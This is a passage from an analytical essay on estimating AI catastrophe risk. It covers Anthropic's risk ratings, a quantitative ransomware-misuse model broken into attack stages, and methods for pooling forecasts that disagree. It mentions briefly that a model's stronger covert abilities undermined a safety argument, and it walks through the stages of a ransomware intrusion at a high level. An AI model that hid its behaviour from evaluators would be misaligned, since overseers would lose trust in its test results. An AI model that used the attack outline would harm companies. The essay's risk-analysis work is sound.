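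Anthropic attributed the August change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Raising the rating for that reason fits the formula of Ord and colleagues, since a higher chance of a flawed argument means a higher total risk. But the single word "low" then covers both the danger from the models and the chance that the argument is flawed, so readers can't tell which one Anthropic thinks has increased. The remedy would be to change the models in the first case and to gather better evidence in the second.

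Anthropic separated its risk rating from its confidence in that rating, at least in words, when it assessed the risk that AI will automate research and development. According to a news report on Webull, it kept the rating at "low" but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models.

Outside reviewers can also assess the argument separately from the rating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That is a finding about P(A), and the risk could still have been very low.

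Some flaws are discovered only much later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. After disclosing the gap, the company revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. One case can't establish a rate, but it makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic for arguments of this kind.

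For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated an existing argument instead of writing a new one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the argument has eight main claims. The model's greater capabilities weakened two of them, and its stronger covert abilities cast some doubt on a third, but Anthropic left the rating at "low" because it thought its conclusions had more support than they needed. If several lines of evidence are each sufficient on their own, losing part of one matters little, as with the two seven-part arguments. But if they all depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in use, they could fail together.

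Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating, but worried that updating an old argument for each release makes it easy to dismiss every small change and keep the argument too long. Suppose that at each update there is a 2% chance that the argument stops working and the company doesn't notice. After five updates, the chance that the company is relying on an argument that no longer works is almost 10%, even though no single release seemed to change much.

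## Risk models that adjust a historical rate

Some analysts estimate how much AI will add to harm that people already suffer. In a *baseline-and-adjustment model*, they take a rate of harm from a time when AI played little part, split it into factors, and ask experts how AI would change each one. The baseline is based on class frequencies where records exist, and the adjustments are credences.

The most detailed public examples concern cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who tamper with invoices to a leading state's hackers who steal weapons designs. Its predecessor, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered a single factor, the chance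 that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware. The experts consulted for that paper thought the AI of early 2025 might raise that chance by 5–10%.

All nine models have the same form:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

### The baseline for one kind of ransomware

One of the nine covers double extortion of companies with revenues of $10–50 million. Criminals break in through a flaw in a public-facing website or device, copy the company's data, encrypt its files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data secret. They work in groups of about ten people, called affiliates, and use ransomware supplied by a larger gang.

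Nobody keeps a register of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number by multiplying a total by a series of fractions. They assumed 700 affiliates, of which about 200 are groups of this size. If 40% of those attack companies of this size, 80 remain. If 40% of the 80 use double extortion and 29% of those get in through a software flaw, about 10 remain.

Some of these fractions come from records, but the records often cover a slightly different class. For example, the 29% comes from a survey, where it is the share of ransomware incidents that began with a software flaw. The model uses it as the share of groups that exploit such flaws. The two shares would differ if these groups attacked more often than others.

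The steps of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Each percentage is the probability that a step succeeds if the attack reaches it.

| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Credence, partly from measured frequencies |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Credence |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% | Credence |
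| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% | Credence |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% | Credence |
| Finding the important systems | 85% | 70% to 95% | Credence |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% | Credence |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 75% to 95% | Credence |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80% to 100% | Credence |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% | Credence |
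| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60% to 90% | Credence |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Survey average, adjusted, times a measured payment rate of 30% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $0.3m to $1.5m | Survey average |
| Hardest test task that AI can solve | None | | Benchmark score, used as a proxy |

The probabilities of the nine steps multiply to 6.4%, so the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

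Most of the inputs are credences about frequencies, which Kaplan and Garrick called the probability of frequency. The 60% in the third row is the analysts' best guess at how often such groups get in, and the range shows how unsure they are. Murray and colleagues drafted the numbers and a specialist reviewed them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. So a specialist can spot a badly wrong number, though one such test can't show that the other numbers are accurate.

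The figure of 200 attempts is particularly uncertain. An estimate from staff time gave 150 a year, and one from the income a group would need to stay motivated gave 400. A third, from recorded attacks, gave 350 by assuming three or four successes per person per year, ten people in a group, and a 10% success rate. But some of those records count victims per affiliate, not per person. The LockBit gang, for instance, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. Elsewhere in the model, an affiliate counts as a whole group. If it does here too, the successes should not be multiplied by ten, and the estimate falls to about 35 attempts a year.

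Murray and colleagues checked their result against total ransom payments. The ten groups in their model would collect about $21 million a year. If everyone collecting ransoms earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, compared with a recorded total of $813 million for 2024. The rough match is mildly reassuring, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss. Errors in the estimates could also offset each other, for example if the model assumed too many groups and too few attempts.

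### Adjusting each factor for AI

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws of the kind that companies pay outsiders to report. Experts estimated each factor on the assumption that a certain task was the hardest an AI could solve and that attackers had full access to that AI. They did this for tasks of increasing difficulty, and their estimates link a benchmark score to the inputs of the risk model.

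Real AI systems don't fit such a scale exactly. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had found by late 2025 was for a system that detected five of 47 flaws. They ranked the flaws from easiest to hardest, and these five were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to detect the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder, although it had detected only two of those 14.

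Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists. These are the simulated specialists' most likely values:

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that masters both benchmarks |
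|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Ransom, allowing for victims who don't pay | $165,000 | $211,000 | $186,000 |
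| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

With the other steps at their baseline values, the estimated loss is about $250 million a year for the AI of October 2025 and $560 million for the stronger AI. Each factor in the middle column is at most 30% above its baseline, but together they multiply the loss by about 2.4. A small but consistent bias in the experts' answers would compound in the same way.

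Some of the simulated answers are inconsistent. They imply that attackers are slightly worse at running malicious code with the stronger AI than with the weaker one, even though the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

The human experts expected much larger effects than the simulated specialists did. The specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities that are multiplied together are each 70% lower, the result is only 9% as large. This helps explain why the two panels' estimates of the increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

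The humans also disagreed among themselves about the number of groups. Some thought AI would bring in newcomers by supplying the technical skill they lacked. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted by a ransomware gang. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. If acceptance is the main barrier, even a perfect benchmark score would be little help in predicting how many groups there will be.

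### How far one input moves the result

Because the model is nearly a pure product, it is easy to see how much each input matters. The following table starts from the $102 million baseline and moves one input at a time to the ends of its range:

| Input changed | Loss at the low end | Loss at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | $10m | $408m |
| Attempts per group | $38m | $255m |
| Running malicious code | $41m | $184m |
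| Getting into the network | $43m | $153m |
| Recovery cost | $58m | $208m |
| Ransom | $88m | $131m |

For this baseline, a better count of criminal groups would be worth far more than better data on ransoms.

Setting every input to its low end at once gives a loss of about $29,000 a year, and setting every input to its high end gives about $16 billion. A range that wide is useless, and it is very unlikely that all the inputs are wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore used *Monte Carlo simulation*, which works as follows:

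1. Fit a curve to each expert's range for each factor.
2. Pick one expert at random and draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
3. Multiply the values to get a yearly loss.
4. Repeat many times (100,000 for the simulated specialists) and record how the results are spread.

For the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of the simulated specialists' results ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, with a peak at about $103 million. The baseline of $102 million is a product of most likely values, and the matching figure with AI is about $250 million, so the peak's closeness to the baseline does not mean that AI made no difference. When a curve has a long upper tail, its peak can lie far below the product of the inputs' peaks.

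Murray and colleagues avoided this trap by comparing means, but means depend on the width of the ranges. For quantities, they used a curve whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. With a most likely value of 10 and a range from 0 to 100, the mean is about 23. If an expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the mean drops to about 11.

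In the study, the simulated specialists often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the means. This is one reason the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine models, those for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The other reason is that the specialists expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The risk rose in the other seven models.

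The simulation covers only epistemic uncertainty about the average yearly loss and leaves out random variation from year to year. This omission hardly matters for the ransomware model, because the baseline has about 130 successful attacks a year, but it matters much more for attacks on power grids. A 1% annual chance of a $10 billion blackout has an average cost of $100 million a year, but most years would cost nothing. A regulator therefore can't use a distribution of average losses to find the probability of a billion-dollar loss in a given year. A second layer of simulation could add the yearly variation, and Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

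### Dependence between the steps

Multiplying the step probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

To see why the condition matters, suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half have strong defences, so that each step succeeds 30% of the time. Overall, each step succeeds 60% of the time. Companies where the first step succeeds mostly have weak defences, so the second step then succeeds 75% of the time. The chance that both steps succeed is therefore 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%, whereas multiplying 60% by 60% would give 36%.

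Murray and colleagues asked their experts for conditional probabilities of this kind. This is better than much of the published work on quantifying AI risk, which tends to overlook dependence, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). But the method still relies on the experts remembering the condition while they answer dozens of questions.

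The model omits two other kinds of dependence. More criminals would presumably join in if attacks succeeded more often, but the model doesn't link the two factors. The simulation draws each factor separately once it has picked an expert, yet an expert who underrates AI at one step may well underrate it at the next. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation that nuclear engineers found in their estimates for valves. Leaving out this correlation probably makes the final range too narrow.

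### Weak records and weak proxies

The baseline can only be as accurate as the incident records. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often don't report attacks or never notice them. Published counts can also measure very different things. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each person Murray and colleagues think works in ransomware. That source presumably counts every scan or phishing email as an attempt.

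Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware gang Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without encrypting anything. LockBit affiliates' average ransom fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the gang. Defenders adapt too, but the models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates. But experts asked for a typical value and a range may give too little weight to rare, enormous losses, which would lower the estimates.

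The baseline will also get harder to update. Murray and colleagues mostly used records from before criminals widely adopted AI. Newer records already include some of AI's effect, so applying the same adjustments to them would count that effect twice.

The benchmark scores may be the weakest part of these models. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model and doesn't measure risk itself. Some factors are only remotely connected to the benchmark used to estimate them. Murray and colleagues tied ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, and Murray and colleagues accept that ransom size may have little to do with either.

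For these reasons, they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They see more value in publishing numbers that other experts can dispute one by one, and the argument over the number of groups supports this view. The models are also testable in principle, because analysts would have to revise a model that predicted a tenfold rise in losses if none appeared. A 2.4-fold effect would be much harder to detect, because one survey found that the average ransom payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year and another found that it halved the next.

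### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A model that multiplies a historical rate doesn't work for an attack that has never happened. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. The analyst then has to estimate directly how often such attacks would happen with AI available, which she can only do for an attack that someone has imagined.

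Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main limitation of current AI risk analysis. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Insurers often model total losses as

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the random number of events and each Z is the loss from one event. To give Z a distribution, an insurer has to know something about what could go wrong. A drug regulator usually does. She may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but she knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs. For frontier AI, Carpenter and colleagues think that even the list of harms is missing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise describe the frameworks for anticipating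 misuse as immature.

As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose making the list longer. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme gave them a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specified the street corner, time of day and wind speed, and asked how much they would have to pay.

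Keeping the two teams apart is sensible, since people who have just written a vivid story may believe it too easily. Writing out a frightening idea in detail could also lower some estimates, if the idea turns out to need several implausible steps.

However, the underwriters would have no frequencies either, so their probabilities would still be credences. The story is also too detailed, because the probability of a bomb at that corner at 11 o'clock on that particular Tuesday is practically zero. It is useful for estimating costs, but to estimate a probability, someone must treat it as an example of a wider class of attacks and decide how wide that class should be, which is the reference class problem again.

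Some catastrophes will remain unimagined however many stories the writers produce. Kaplan and Garrick had an older answer to this objection, which critics often raised against reactor studies. They made the list of scenarios complete by definition by adding one called "other", which contains everything the analysts have not thought of. An analyst can have a credence in "other" without being able to describe the event.

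The probability of an unlisted attack is hard to choose. If an analyst assumes a 1% annual chance of one that costs $10 billion, expected annual losses rise by $100 million, about as much as the whole ransomware baseline. A 0.1% chance would add only $10 million. After a few years without such an attack, the analyst still couldn't tell which probability is better.

Leaving out the residual scenario amounts to giving "other" a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem within each scenario. Networks like theirs can include a "leak" term for unmodelled routes to success. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that such routes exist. In the ransomware model, a 1% leak would raise the probability of success from 6.4% to about 7.3% and the yearly loss from $102 million to about $117 million.

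Scenario writing could give analysts some basis for the residual estimate. If each new round of stories turns up several serious risks that nobody had listed, the list is probably far from complete, and the estimate for "other" should be high. Analysts have some reason to lower that estimate if repeated rounds by different teams turn up nothing new, though the teams may all share the same blind spots.

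## Combining estimates that disagree

Murray and colleagues picked one expert at random for each run of their ransomware simulation, which in effect averaged the experts' distributions. Averaging is the most familiar way to combine estimates that disagree, but other methods can give very different answers.

Suppose that before M's audit, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gives M a 10% probability of being faulty. An analyst who has studied M gives 1%. M's developer could combine these numbers in at least four ways:

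| Method | Probability that M is faulty | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 5.5% | The developer thinks each forecast equally likely to be the one she should follow |
| Average the log-odds | 3.2% | Both forecasters had the same evidence but interpreted it differently |
| Use the analyst's number | 1% | The analyst started from the 10% base rate |
| Multiply the odds | 0.11% | The analyst started from even odds and used only independent evidence |

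Averaging the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) amounts to taking the square root of the product of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so the result is about 1 to 30. Multiplying the odds without taking the root gives 1 to 891. Among 1,000 models with the same pair of forecasts, the four methods would predict about 55, 32, 10 and 1 faulty ones.

The last two answers both come from Bayes' theorem. The likelihood ratio of the analyst's evidence is her final odds divided by her starting odds. The developer can multiply the base-rate odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio, as she would after an audit:

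| Probability the analyst started from | Likelihood ratio of her evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 18% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.11% |

The analyst reports 1% in every row. If she started from 1% and learned nothing, her forecast gives the developer no reason to move away from the base rate. If she started from 0.5%, she found evidence of a fault, and the combined probability is higher than either forecast.

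The most dangerous mistake is to multiply the odds when the analyst has already used the base rate. This counts the base rate twice and makes M look about nine times safer than the evidence supports. The developer can avoid it by asking the analyst what probability she started from before choosing a formula.

### Averaging probabilities

The average of the probabilities is called the *linear pool*. For n forecasters, it gives an event A the probability

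P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out the case for it. Suppose a group's probability for an event should depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, and that the group should adopt its members' view whenever they agree about everything. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both requirements. The first requirement also makes the pool hard to manipulate, because nobody can change the group's probability for one event by adding another event to the agenda.

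One drawback is that each forecaster must be given the same weight for every event, even those outside her expertise. Suppose a data specialist gives a 30% probability to a fault in M's data and 10% to a fault in its code, while a programmer gives 10% and 30%. Both give 60% to M having no fault. If the developer trusts each of them completely on their own subject, she gets 30% for each fault and 60% for no fault, which adds up to 120%.

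A more serious problem arises when new evidence comes in. Suppose the audit flags M, which multiplies the odds of a fault by 16. If the two forecasters update first, their probabilities rise to 64% and 14%, which average 39%. If the developer averages first and then updates the 5.5% average, she gets 48%. The evidence is the same, so the order shouldn't matter. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure for a group, but not as a way of using the group's evidence.

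### Averaging log-odds

The *logarithmic pool*, also called the geometric pool, avoids this problem. It gives each possible outcome ω the probability

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where the weights again add up to 1 and c is chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. With only two outcomes, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the result as an average of the experts' Bayesian evidence.

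With equal weights, the pool gives M a 3.2% probability of being faulty before the flag and 35% after it, whether the forecasters update before or after pooling. Getting the same result either way is called *external Bayesianity*. The order in which an analyst combines experts can still matter, although Lohn describes external Bayesianity as meaning that it doesn't. If an analyst pools two experts equally and then pools the result equally with a third, the third expert gets half the total weight.

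One very confident forecaster can dominate the logarithmic pool. If the analyst had given M a one-in-a-billion probability of being faulty, the pool would give about 1 in 100,000, compared with 5% for the linear pool. If any forecaster gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the other forecasts are.

The result can also depend on how finely the forecasters divide the possibilities. Suppose the base-rate forecaster splits his 10% into 9% for a data fault and 1% for a code fault, and the analyst splits her 1% into 0.1% and 0.9%. Pooling the probabilities of a data fault, a code fault and no fault gives M a 2.0% probability of having either fault, instead of 3.2%. The pooled probability falls because the forecasters disagree about the cause, even though their overall probabilities of a fault haven't changed.

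### Shared and private evidence

Both averaging methods keep the result between the highest and lowest forecasts. This is reasonable when the forecasters have the same evidence, but it can be badly wrong when they don't. In an example from Dietrich and List, every member of a climate panel gives a 90% probability to greenhouse gases passing a critical threshold. If each started from a much lower probability and reached 90% on separate private evidence, the panel has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 90%.

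The same applies to M. Suppose two analysts both start from the 10% base rate, examine different parts of M, and arrive at a 1% probability of a fault, so each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/11. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds of a fault are 1/9 × 1/11 × 1/11, a probability of about 0.09%. Averaging the two estimates would give 1%, which reflects only one analyst's evidence.

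The *multiplicative pool* is designed for this case. It multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, along with a correction for what they had in common. If n forecasters share a prior p, the correction is to divide by p(ω)^(n−1), so that the prior counts only once. For two forecasters and two outcomes, with o for odds, this is

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

The original two forecasts for M combine to 1% if the shared prior odds o₀ are 1 to 9, and to 0.11% if those odds are even. Pollock and Thorn used the same formulas for overlapping classes, which are replaced here by forecasters.

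Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling gives the same result whether one member learns something privately before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. However, they assume that the private evidence is independent. Two analysts who used the same interpretability tool could share its errors, and multiplying their probabilities would then overstate what they know. Many real panels have partly shared evidence, and no simple pooling method is right for them.

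A *supra-Bayesian* approach treats each forecast as evidence, like an audit result. Suppose the analyst has a long record, in which she put the probability of a fault at about 1% for 60% of the sound models and 10% of the faulty ones. If she gives the same forecast for M, its likelihood ratio is 1/6, and the probability that M is faulty falls from 10% to about 1.8%. This avoids guessing how she reached her number. But Dietrich and List point out that the approach requires a probability for every possible set of forecasts under every possible outcome, and it is unclear where a group would get these. Few people who forecast AI risk have a long enough record for this approach.

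### Averaging over one's own hypotheses

A linear average is correct when the developer is averaging over her own hypotheses. Suppose she has two hypotheses about how the fault arises and considers them equally likely. M has a 10% probability of being faulty if the first is true and 1% if the second is true. By the rules of probability, her credence that M is faulty must be 5.5%.

In this case, she can average before or after updating. A flag is more than twice as likely under the first theory (12.5%) as under the second (5.75%), so it also raises her credence in the first theory from 50% to about 68%. Averaging the updated probabilities of 64% and 14% with the new weights gives 48%, the same as updating the 5.5% directly. The linear pool of two people's estimates gave a different answer only because the developer kept their weights fixed, as though the flag were no evidence of whom to trust.

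*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, shows how much the distinction can matter. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, who assumed that human-level general AI had already been invented. They estimated the probabilities of six steps, taken from an earlier model by Carlsmith, that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause an existential catastrophe. When asked directly for the overall risk, they gave an average of 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%.

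Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why we see no alien civilisations. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. Roughly half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of at least 50%.

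Bates was right that people easily overlook how much a few low answers reduce a long product, and this effect explains the low results. If four steps have probabilities of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is already down to 1.3%, and the last step can't raise it even at 100%.

The geometric mean can give the wrong probability. Suppose you flip a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. Your credence that the chosen coin will land heads should be 50%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, so the two add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

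Bates actually took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the correct 50% in this symmetric case. The problem returns when the possibilities aren't symmetric around 50%. Suppose a game is equally likely to give you a 1% chance or a 49% chance of winning. Your overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you would gain $5 a game on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would refuse to play.

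The simulation has the same problem. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it must exceed 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was just under 10%. Calculating it doesn't require a simulation, because when the answers are drawn independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means.

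In the study of alien civilisations, the method was used to estimate whether any exist. The average number of civilisations was a poor guide to that, because an average of five billion is compatible with a 50% chance that there are none. But for AI, each simulated result is itself a probability of catastrophe, and the arithmetic mean of those results is the probability that matters for a bet.

Bates had a reasonable defence, however. The geometric mean of odds is a common default for pooling the opinions of people with similar evidence, and his inputs were opinions. He also acknowledged that the arithmetic mean was higher and might be closer to fair betting odds. His main point was that any average hides the spread. Suppose a house's annual risk of fire is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired it, with an average of about 10%. The owner should first find out who did the wiring,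 which would be pointless if the risk were known to be 10%. Bates similarly wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

That advice is sound, but his survey can't show that we probably live in a low-risk world. A respondent might answer 50% because she thinks a step depends on pure luck, or because she thinks it is either almost certain or almost impossible and doesn't know which. Both answers count the same in the survey. Its "worlds" combine different people's answers, so the spread among them measures disagreement at least as much as any fact about AI.

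Combining answers from different people also removes any tendency for a respondent to give consistently low or high answers. Bates named this as one of the method's main weaknesses. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives a geometric mean of the odds of about 2.3%, somewhat higher than the headline figure.

### Reconciling forecasts with data

The developer has to know what each forecast is based on to choose a pooling formula. If she has enough data on outcomes, she can instead compare the forecasts with what happened. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) introduced a procedure that uses data from a large group of cases on which the forecasts disagree to determine which forecast to correct. Roth and Tolbert later applied this procedure to the reference class problem.

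For example, suppose the base-rate forecaster gives each of 10,000 models a 10% chance of being faulty. The analyst gives 3,000 of them a 1% chance and agrees with him about the rest. If 60 of the 3,000 turn out to be faulty, the true frequency among them is 2%, so his forecast was off by 8 percentage points and hers by 1. He then changes his forecast for those models to 2%. This is 1 point from her forecast, so with a tolerance of 5 points they no longer disagree.

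If a forecaster's average is off by d in a group that makes up a share μ of all cases, correcting it lowers the forecaster's mean squared error by μd². In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.08², or about 0.0019. As long as the two forecasts differ by more than the tolerance ε on a share α of cases, some correction will lower the error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8, which limits the number of rounds.

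This may seem to conflict with the common finding that equally accurate machine-learning models disagree about many individuals. Roth and colleagues explain that such models usually belong to a restricted class, such as decision trees of a certain depth, while the corrections in their procedure can produce a model outside it. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Du and colleagues have extended the procedure so that the two forecasters also agree on the best action in each case.

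The procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, and two forecasters can agree on 99% of cases and still disagree about the case that matters. Roth and colleagues give the example of Kasey, a man in the remaining 1%. They can't say what his true probability is, but because there are few people like him, an institution can give his case to a panel of experts or use the forecast he would prefer.

If M were such a case, a cautious developer would use the higher forecast to protect the people M might harm. But most forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to compare.

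### Reporting Belief and Plausibility

Lohn argues that a single probability leaves out too much when evidence is this scarce. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ by a factor of hundreds, and he thinks some of that disagreement may come from people answering different questions. In his May 2026 brief, he proposes reporting two other quantities from the theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

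His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you assume that those sides have stars as often as the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

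An expert can give the same information as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). Two very different triplets can give a probability of 0.25:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
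| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that most of it points to safety. The second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard only "25%" couldn't tell them apart, and might miss that research is much more likely to change the second expert's mind.

Combining triplets raises the same questions as pooling probabilities. Lohn describes two rules for independent experts. Both multiply the experts' numbers, but they treat conflicting evidence differently. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance. Applied to the forecasts of 10% and 1% for M, they give:

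| What the rest of each forecast means | Rule | Belief that M is faulty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 10.9% | 100% |
| Evidence that M is sound | Dempster | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Evidence that M is sound | Yager | 0.1% | 10.9% |

Dempster's rule gives the same 0.11% as multiplying the odds. But if both forecasters meant that they had some evidence of a fault and none against it, Belief is about 100 times higher. This is a good reason to ask them what they meant.

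Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different results is an important shortcoming, and that some results are paradoxical. For example, suppose one expert assigns 99% probability to a data fault and 1% to a code fault, and another assigns 99% to a hardware fault and 1% to a code fault. Dempster's rule and the multiplicative pool then make the code fault certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

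The main Bayesian objection is that a decision still requires betting odds. Suppose a safeguard for M costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if M is faulty, so that it is worth buying if the probability of a fault is above 5%. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 10.9% don't determine whether to buy it, because 5% lies between them. The developer can't abstain, because not buying the safeguard is also a decision.

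Lohn's formula turns a triplet into a probability but leaves ignorance out of the calculation. In the second triplet, the 0.25 depends entirely on the 0.4% of the assessment that isn't ignorance. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would give almost 50%. For the die, equal division gives about 42% instead of 33%, while starting from a uniform prior over the share of stars and updating on the three visible sides gives about 37%. Each method amounts to an assumption about the hidden sides, and a Bayesian would want that assumption stated.

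Bayesians can also represent limited evidence without new quantities, for example with a distribution over an unknown rate. Beta(1, 3) and Beta(250, 750) both have a mean of 25%, but a single failure would raise the first mean to 40% and barely change the second. This method is harder to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there may be no rate to estimate. Lohn's two numbers could also be easier to explain to a policymaker.

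Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against each risk. That would have helped with M, where the developer needed to know what evidence lay behind each forecast. He also suggests that high Plausibility might justify stronger policies, which is less convincing. Any claim that nobody has studied has a Plausibility near 100%, including the claim that a particular safety policy would cause a disaster. Plausibility alone therefore can't show which risk to spend the money on.

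## Estimating a catastrophe that has no past cases

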